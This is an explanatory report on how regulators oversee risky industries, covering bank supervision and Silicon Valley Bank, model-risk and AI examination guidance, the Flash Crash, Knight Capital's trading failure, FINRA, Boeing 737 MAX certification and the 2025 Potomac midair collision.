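A company needs a charter to operate as a bank, which in the United States it can get from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, though most of the very largest have federal charters. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises some state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the remaining state-chartered banks and insures deposits.

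Every bank must fund part of its business with its shareholders' money, or capital, which takes losses before depositors do. If a bank has $100 billion of loans and bonds, $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of capital, its assets can lose 8 per cent of their value before it owes more than it owns. Regulators require more capital against risky loans than against government bonds, and they make large banks hold enough liquid assets to pay depositors who want to withdraw their money. A 1991 law requires supervisors to step in as a bank's capital falls. Once capital falls to 2 per cent of total assets, they normally have 90 days to take the bank over.

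Much of bank supervision depends on examiners' judgement. Regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks and visit smaller ones every 12 to 18 months. When examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", which managers have to correct by a set date. If the managers don't, the regulator can impose fines, remove executives or restrict the business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing after its staff had opened accounts without customers' consent, and it kept that limit until 2025. As a last resort, the authority that chartered the bank can close it.

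Examiners' findings are confidential because news of a serious one could start the bank run that examiners hoped to prevent. This makes supervision hard to judge from outside, since the public sees the inquiries that follow bank failures but not the cases in which a bank heeded a warning.

Researchers with access to regulators' data have partly overcome the problem. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that rank lower in other districts. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and they grew no more slowly. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) studies state banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal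 examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Supervision therefore seems to reduce risk, but how much probably depends on who carries it out.

### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion of assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold to raise cash. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. About 94 per cent of the money in their accounts was uninsured, so they risked losing it if the bank failed.

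The Federal Reserve was Silicon Valley Bank's primary federal supervisor, and a dedicated team in San Francisco monitored the bank all year round. In late 2021 the team issued six findings about the bank's plans for surviving a run. In August 2022 it rated the bank's governance as deficient. When the bank failed, 31 findings were still open, about three times the average for similar banks. These details are public because the Federal Reserve (2023) released supervisory papers that it would normally have kept confidential.

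According to the Federal Reserve, a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, put the bank's own board and managers first among the causes of the collapse. The review also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had done too little about the weaknesses they did find. Campbell and Sanneh reported in *Fed’s Barr* that supervisors had noted clear mismanagement months before the collapse.

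Some of the delay was procedural. As the bank grew, it moved from a team that handled regional banks to one that handled large ones, and the new team took until August 2022 to produce its first full set of ratings. Staff then began work on an enforcement agreement, which they hadn't finished seven months later. KQED reported that the review also blamed looser rules adopted in 2019 and a cultural shift towards less assertive supervision for letting the problems worsen. The point about culture deserves some caution because Barr was judging changes that his predecessor had overseen. According to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review concluded that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have saved it.

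The capital rules that force supervisors to act did not help either, because Silicon Valley Bank's official capital ratio looked healthy. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature. By the end of 2022 the bank had about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on such bonds, almost as much as its $16 billion of shareholders' equity. With no rule forcing them to act, supervisors could always wait for more evidence. Before the run, which took less than two days, they had more than a year to act on what they knew.

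The bank's managers had also weakened one of their own warnings. For years, their model of interest-rate risk had shown losses beyond the bank's limits. In April 2022 they changed the model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank, which lowered the reported risk even though the bank still held the same bonds.

### The rules for banks' models

The Federal Reserve and OCC had issued guidance on this kind of problem eleven years earlier. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covers any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula that predicts which borrowers will default. The two agencies tell banks to keep a firm-wide inventory of their models that records each model's purpose, limits and validation dates.

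Validation means checking that a model works as intended. The people who do this should generally be neither the model's builders nor its users. They examine its logic and data, monitor it in use and compare its forecasts with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that a trading desk will lose more than $10 million on one day in a hundred. In a year of 250 trading days, the bank should see two or three such losses. If it sees ten, the model is probably wrong.

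The guidance's main principle is "effective challenge", which means that critics of a model need a reason to find faults, the skill to find them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use, and the bank should review every model at least once a year. A validator with such standing might well have stopped Silicon Valley Bank from changing its deposit assumption. Examiners did not issue a finding about the bank's interest-rate modelling until November 2022.

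In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is shorter and more permissive.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion of assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that produce estimates | Complex ones only, without generative or agentic AI |
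| Independence | Validators should generally have no part in building or using the model | The rigour of the review counts for more than the bank's organisation chart |
| Review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |

The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. The regulators left both out because they are new and changing fast, but older kinds of machine learning are still covered. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that bankers must now sort out many concerns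 about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves.

Michelle Bowman, who followed Barr as vice chair for supervision, has asked whether the guidance on AI is fit for the future, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In the meantime, examiners relied on questioning banks. According to a Reuters report carried in October by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the three regulators were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. State regulators had published a list of questions for their own examiners in September.

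On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining banks' use of AI, titled with the Trump administration's preferred term for the technology. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), no other federal bank regulator had yet issued one specific to AI. Examiners are to focus on the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the system. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers of risk. The lowest covers systems that people control and that hold no customer or financial data, and the highest those that act with significant autonomy and could harm customers or the bank's finances. The framework also covers kill switches for agents that misbehave. But National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of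 “Super Intelligence”* stresses that it creates no enforceable standards, so its effect depends on how strictly examiners apply it.

Examiners' enforcement powers are in dispute. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the regulators to withdraw policy changes that curb them, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Her argument has some force after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners identified problems but did not act on them with urgency.

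### Insurers and their algorithms

The states are the main regulators of American insurers because Congress left insurance regulation to them in 1945. An insurer needs a licence in each state where it sells policies, and its home state takes the lead in checking that it can pay claims. State examiners review each insurer's finances in full at least every five years and rely on regular filings in between, so supervision is less continuous than at a large bank.

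The capital rules are more mechanical. A formula estimates how much capital an insurer needs for its particular risks, and regulators divide its actual capital by a benchmark based on that estimate. If the ratio falls below 2, the insurer must submit a recovery plan. Below 1.5, the regulator examines the company and can order changes. The regulator may take control below 1 and must do so below 0.7. The European Union instead requires enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Both rules depend on the accuracy of the estimates they use.

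State regulators also review many of the prices that insurers charge, so they encounter algorithms that set premiums or flag suspicious claims. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which the states coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI. Under it, insurers should keep a written programme for governing these systems, test them for errors and unfair discrimination, check what outside suppliers provide and hand over records on request. About half the states have since adopted the bulletin. Colorado goes further, with binding rules on how life insurers test and document algorithms that use outside data, such as credit histories.

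Most of this protects customers from unfair treatment and has less to do with sudden failures. The better evidence on sudden failures comes from the stock market.

### The Flash Crash and the circuit breakers

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2.32 pm a fund manager had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

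High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly passed them on to one another. That raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had appeared. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

At 2.45 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to rise. But buyers had withdrawn from the market in individual shares, and some trades went through at a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier.

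The cause of the 2010 flash crash remains in dispute. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders made the fall worse but did not start it. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel, some of them on that day, though it is doubtful that he could have caused the crash alone.

The stock market already had circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading after a large fall. The first threshold was a 10 per cent fall and stopped applying at 2.30 pm, so the breakers did not halt trading. Within weeks regulators introduced five-minute trading pauses for any large company's shares if the price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. From 2013 a new system replaced these pauses. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, and stops trading in the share for five minutes if the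 price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market to 7, 13 and 20 per cent.

The evidence on these trading halts is mixed. The whole-market breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms judged that it had worked as intended, though nobody can know how those days would have gone without it. On 24 August 2015 the single-share system produced 1,278 pauses, which made it harder to price funds that hold many shares. In January 2016 China introduced a whole-market breaker with thresholds of only 5 and 7 per cent. Prices hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, possibly because investors rushed to sell before the market closed, and the authorities suspended the breaker. The most encouraging case is a single event, the five-second pause in Chicago, after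 which prices began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Circuit breakers respond to price moves after orders have reached the market. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to block dangerous orders before they leave the firm. Knight Capital handled about a tenth of American share trading. It had been subject to the rule for a year when its order-routing software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012.

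The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to old code. Knight's router, which split large "parent" orders into small "child" orders, still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares already traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

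In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

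From 8.01 am on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9.30, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending child orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

Staff then looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

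The Knight account where the unexplained trades piled up had a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed it in about a second, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The new circuit breakers didn't stop the trading either. At the time, the pauses for single shares did not apply in the first 15 minutes of trading.

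The SEC found breaches of almost every main part of the rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

| What the Market Access Rule required | What Knight lacked |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed the firm's capital limits | Any automatic link between firm-wide limits and the sending of orders |
| Block erroneous or duplicate orders | A comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
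| Maintain adequate controls and a written description of them | A second check on new code, a plan for emergencies and a complete list of systems |
| Review the controls regularly | Any review of what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance each year | A valid certificate: the one he signed confirmed only that "processes" existed |

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

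Hart and colleagues argue that private owners neglect harm that falls on others. Here most of the harm fell on Knight, which needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days and merged with a rival the following year. The firm had a strong financial reason to spend a few minutes checking the eighth server, so the failure looks more like poor organisation than profitable neglect. It also shows the limits of a rule that the regulator enforces only after a failure. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013), which is less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost.

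The guidance on bank models would not have caught the fault in Knight's router even if Knight had been a bank, because the router followed fixed instructions and produced orders, not estimates. Agentic AI forms its own estimates and then acts on them, so it can make mistakes in both.

### FINRA, a regulator that the industry pays for

Knight answered to both the SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which some proposals for regulating frontier AI are modelled. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body funded and partly run by its industry that sets and enforces rules for its members. It was formed in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed member firms. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers.

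Almost any broker that deals with the public must belong to FINRA. Members' fees provide most of its income, though public representatives outnumber industry representatives on its board. FINRA can inspect firms, demand records, impose fines and bar people from the business. The SEC approves its rules, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects FINRA itself. Since 2017 FINRA has also required people who design or significantly change trading algorithms to pass an examination and register.

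Industry money pays for a lot of inspection. In the early 2010s, FINRA and the SEC together examined roughly half of all brokers each year. The SEC alone was responsible for larger investment advisers, and it examined only about one in ten of them. But inspection did not ensure that firms complied. The Market Access Rule required firms to describe their controls in writing, partly so that SEC and FINRA examiners could check them. Knight Capital's description was still incomplete a year after the rule took effect.

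FINRA's record on fraud is uneven. A committee of its own board found in 2009 that staff had missed repeated warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion Ponzi scheme. The industry's influence over FINRA may not explain this failure, since SEC examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997 and the SEC also failed to act on detailed tips about Bernard Madoff's larger fraud. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records to show that about 7 per cent of advisers had a history of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44 per cent of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA publishes more about individual offenders than bank supervisors publish about banks, but it allows many of them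 to keep working in the industry.

FINRA's power to expel a firm has also become less certain. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would have put the firm out of business before any government body had considered the case. FINRA can still investigate and bring charges, but under that ruling a firm facing immediate expulsion can keep trading until the SEC has reviewed its case.

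## Passenger aircraft and air traffic control: a private maker and a public operator under one agency

Bank examiners come from outside the firms they supervise, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets an aircraft maker's own employees make many of the official findings that a design meets the safety rules. This practice is called delegated certification. The FAA also runs the country's air traffic control and oversees its safety, so it supervises both a private manufacturer, Boeing, and a public operator that is part of the FAA itself. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and a midair collision near Washington killed 67 in January 2025.

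### How the FAA approves an airliner

An airliner needs approval at three stages, with a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the FAA which rules apply and how it will show that the design meets them. It then carries out tests and analyses, and an engineer examines the results and determines whether the design complies with each rule.

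That engineer may work for the manufacturer. The FAA (2026) says the Boeing staff who hold this authority form an independent group within the company and represent the agency. Boeing pays them, much as AI developers pay for some of the audits of their own models. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work during the MAX project, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans by late 2016.

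The MAX needed only an amended version of the 737's existing type certificate. After the crashes the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's report, explains that the MAX had to meet a mixture of rules, some dating from 1967 and some from the 2010s. Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to the older 737, because pilots could then switch to it without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

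### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose pointed steeply upwards relative to the oncoming air, the engine casings produced lift, which made the control column easier to pull back than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

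Boeing first designed MCAS for tight, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never fly. It acted only if a sensor measured a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and other instruments measured strong g-forces. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed. Slow flight doesn't produce strong g-forces, so Boeing removed the g-force condition. The stabiliser also has less effect in slow air, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

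A high angle-of-attack reading was now enough to trigger MCAS. The MAX has a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds. When the pilots used their own switches to move the stabiliser back, MCAS waited five seconds and started again if the sensor reading was still high. Two full activations in a row could push the stabiliser to its limit, a little under 5 degrees. The FAA (2021) review of the aircraft's return to service listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as its first two safety issues.

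### How Boeing classified the hazard

Whether one sensor was enough depended on how serious a false activation would be. Certification guidance sorts failures by their effects and sets a maximum probability for each class.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Smaller safety margins and more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
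| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and no single fault may cause it |

Boeing classified a false MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure, which allowed the system to depend on one sensor. The limit for major failures was one per 100,000 flight hours. Airlines had 387 MAX aircraft by March 2019. If each flew eight hours a day, the fleet would fly about 1.1 million hours a year and could have 11 such failures a year without exceeding the limit. That would be tolerable only if pilots recovered practically every time.

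Boeing assumed pilots would respond quickly to a false MCAS activation, because FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to expect pilots to correct heavy control forces immediately. In simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but didn't reproduce the sensor failure that might cause this movement. Such a failure also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and sets off speed and altitude alerts. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic.

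### What Boeing told the FAA

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments as MCAS changed, and never presented it to the FAA as one complete function. Information about MCAS was scattered across many documents. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote that MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one, and asked whether poor communication had contributed to the failure to consider the consequences.

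Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft manual for pilots, with the FAA's agreement. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed was therefore not fully aware of the system. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about the extension of MCAS to low-speed flight. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022, after his lawyers argued that other FAA staff already knew about the change. If they did, the information did not reach the group that decided on training.

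### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS soon after take-off from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times, but the aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then told airlines to handle a runaway stabiliser by switching off its electric motor. That December it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

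On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA, which could have grounded it at any time since October, did so on 13 March.

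The MAX had two crashes in roughly 650,000 flights, a fatal accident rate eight or nine times the world average, which Hart put at one per 2.5 to 3 million flights. At the average rate, the chance of two or more crashes in that many flights is 2 to 3 per cent. Bad luck was therefore an unlikely explanation, and the stronger evidence against it was that both aircraft had crashed in the same way.

### Was delegation to blame?

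According to the technical review, most aviation authorities delegate, and the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Its oversight office was short of experienced engineers, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made findings for the agency. In a 2016 internal survey that Congress later published, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt such pressure.

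The House of Representatives' transportation committee was harsher. Its final report, as quoted in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. The majority's staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound.

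These conclusions can be reconciled. If FAA engineers had done all the work themselves, they could still have accepted the same assumption about pilots' reactions, since it came from the FAA's own guidance, but they would have been more likely to notice that the limit on MCAS had quadrupled. The case partly fits the Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model, because Boeing stood to gain from avoiding simulator training while passengers bore much of the risk. But the crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion, so its managers must also have badly underestimated the danger.

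### The 2020 reform and the missing bolts

In November 2020 the FAA let the MAX fly again in the United States. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots.

A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each engineer it delegates to, and it cannot delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The Act also made it illegal for a company's managers to interfere with these engineers. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing's procedures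 still left room for retaliation against the engineers.

The Act dealt mainly with design, and Boeing's next serious failure was in production. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Factory workers had removed the panel for a repair, and someone had put it back without the four bolts that secured it. Boeing had no record of the removal. The NTSB, which investigates air accidents as well as rail ones, blamed Boeing for inadequate training and oversight, and cited weak FAA surveillance as a contributing factor.

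Delegation to Boeing does not explain this failure. In 2019 the FAA had withdrawn Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so the agency itself had certified the Alaska aircraft. Whoever inspected the finished airliner was unlikely to find that bolts were missing behind a cabin wall.

The FAA sought $3.1 million in fines from Boeing for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including those related to the panel blowout (Fortune, 2025). Boeing takes in that much revenue in less than half an hour. The FAA's cap on MAX production at 38 aircraft a month was a much heavier penalty, because Boeing collects most of an aircraft's price on delivery.

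### What Boeing has regained

The FAA has since returned much of Boeing's authority. In 2025 it renewed the company's delegation for three years. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, according to an FAA statement. On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority to issue all of these certificates, after the FAA found that production quality was comparable in the weeks when Boeing issued them and the weeks when the agency did.

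Alternating weeks made for a good comparison because the factories, workers and designs stayed the same. Boeing's inspectors did about as well as the FAA's on the defects that inspections find. But the comparison could not measure how many defects both missed, and Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was watching.

The FAA has kept tighter control over design. Before it approved the smaller MAX 7 in August, the agency did or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' responses, according to a second FAA statement (2026). It approved the larger MAX 10 on 20 October. Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial model certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. Boeing test-flew the aircraft for more than 2,000 hours and added an improved angle-of-attack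 system, which it plans to fit across the MAX family. KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) notes that approval came nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled the aircraft, whereas the original MAX took less than five years from application to approval.

*Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in late November that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line.

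### The collision over the Potomac

The FAA both regulates and operates air traffic control. Its Air Traffic Organization employs the controllers and designs the routes. Since 2004 a separate office within the FAA, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, has overseen the organisation's safety.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on Route 4, a charted helicopter route past Reagan National Airport. A controller asked the crew of an incoming regional jet to land on runway 33, whose approach crosses that route. The two aircraft collided at 278 feet, above the route's maximum of 200 feet. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach.

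In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) describes how each safeguard failed. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were present to split the work. The helicopter's crew said they could see the jet and took responsibility for avoiding it, but they had probably not identified it. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but a brief radio transmission from the helicopter blocked the instruction.

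Automatic warnings did little to help. The controller's system sounded an alert, but alerts were audible during 18 of his transmissions in the half hour before the collision, and earlier research had estimated that more than 80 per cent of such alerts were a nuisance. The jet's collision-avoidance system warned its pilots of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. Its designers had blocked instructions to climb or descend below 900 feet during descent to prevent false alarms. In a simulation, a system using position broadcasts from other aircraft gave the pilots their first warning 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB had long wanted wider use of this technology, but in November 2024 the FAA declined to add new requirements.

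### The near misses on file

Several collections of data already pointed to the danger around the airport.

| Evidence | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, including 348 within 500 feet |
| Automated risk reports | October 2021 to December 2024 | An average of 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile and 400 vertical feet |
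| Instructions from airliners' collision-avoidance systems | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month within ten nautical miles |
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports mentioning close calls with helicopters |

Many of these encounters were legal, because pilots who can see each other may pass closer than controllers would otherwise allow, so the counts don't measure narrowly avoided collisions. Even so, 348 passes within 500 feet should have prompted a review of the routes. The FAA hadn't used the radar data for this purpose. Its staff reviewed 874 automated risk reports from the area between June 2022 and May 2025 and classified none as a near midair collision, mainly because they were checking for rule violations.

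Controllers had spotted the problem without the data. After a near miss in the same place in 2013, a working group in the tower proposed moving or closing that section of Route 4, but managers didn't act on the proposal. The group then asked for warnings of "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground. The agency was required to review the chart every year but couldn't produce records of any reviews. Six weeks after the collision, it removed the section from the chart.

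NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the Board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations in January 2026, with 33 of the recommendations addressed to the FAA. AVweb reported that the Board's probable cause centred on the placement of the helicopter route so close to a runway approach. Homendy described pressure on controllers to "make it work" as traffic grew, and former staff who feared retaliation for raising safety problems. The FAA has no shareholders to profit from extra flights, so a public operator can evidently come to favour output over safety without a profit motive.

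It's harder to say how much the FAA's dual role contributed. An overseer outside the agency might have pressed for the route review that never happened. The Board wants the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit the organisation's safety management and an independent panel to review its culture, which suggests the Board doesn't trust the FAA to do either alone. But the Army, a separate body, also missed the danger. It had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data, and its pilots had filed no reports of near midair collisions in the area.

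### Separate operators in Canada and Britain

Canada's transport ministry sold its air traffic control service in 1996 to Nav Canada, a private company without shareholders. Airlines and other users pay for the service, and the ministry regulates its safety. In 2001 Britain separated its operator, NATS, from the Civil Aviation Authority and sold about half of it, mostly to a group of airlines. The authority still regulates the safety of NATS.

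The US Government Accountability Office studied five separated operators in 2005, including these two, and found that safety had stayed the same or improved after separation. This suggests that separation does not harm safety, but it is weak evidence that separation helps, because safety was improving in most rich countries anyway.

Collision counts don't settle the matter either. No airliner has been in a fatal midair collision in Canadian airspace since 1996. But American airlines went about 38 years without one under the FAA before 2025, and Canada has roughly a fifth of the traffic. At the American rate per unit of traffic, Canada would have about an 85 per cent chance of going 30 years without such a collision.

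Separating the regulator from the operator does not prevent the same kind of mistake. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The controller worked for Skyguide, a Swiss state-owned company with an outside regulator. He was covering two workstations alone, and technicians had switched off part of his warning system.

In Britain's best-known recent air traffic control failure, on 28 August 2023, NATS's software received a valid flight plan in which two distant places had the same code. The main system and its identical backup could not interpret the route, and both shut down within seconds to avoid passing bad data to controllers. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour. More than 700,000 passengers suffered delays or cancellations, but nobody was hurt.

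### The long fall in accident rates

These failures interrupted a large improvement in safety. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in the *Journal of Air Transport Management* in 2024 that in 1968–77 a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world had a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed, and that by 2018–22 the chance was 1 in 13.7 million. The later figure includes the second MAX crash. Hart noted in 2019 that only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in more than ten years.

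The FAA delegated throughout this period, so delegation is compatible with a very low accident rate, and it may have helped. A manufacturer's engineers usually know a new system better than any regulator can, and relying on them frees government specialists to work on the riskiest questions. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

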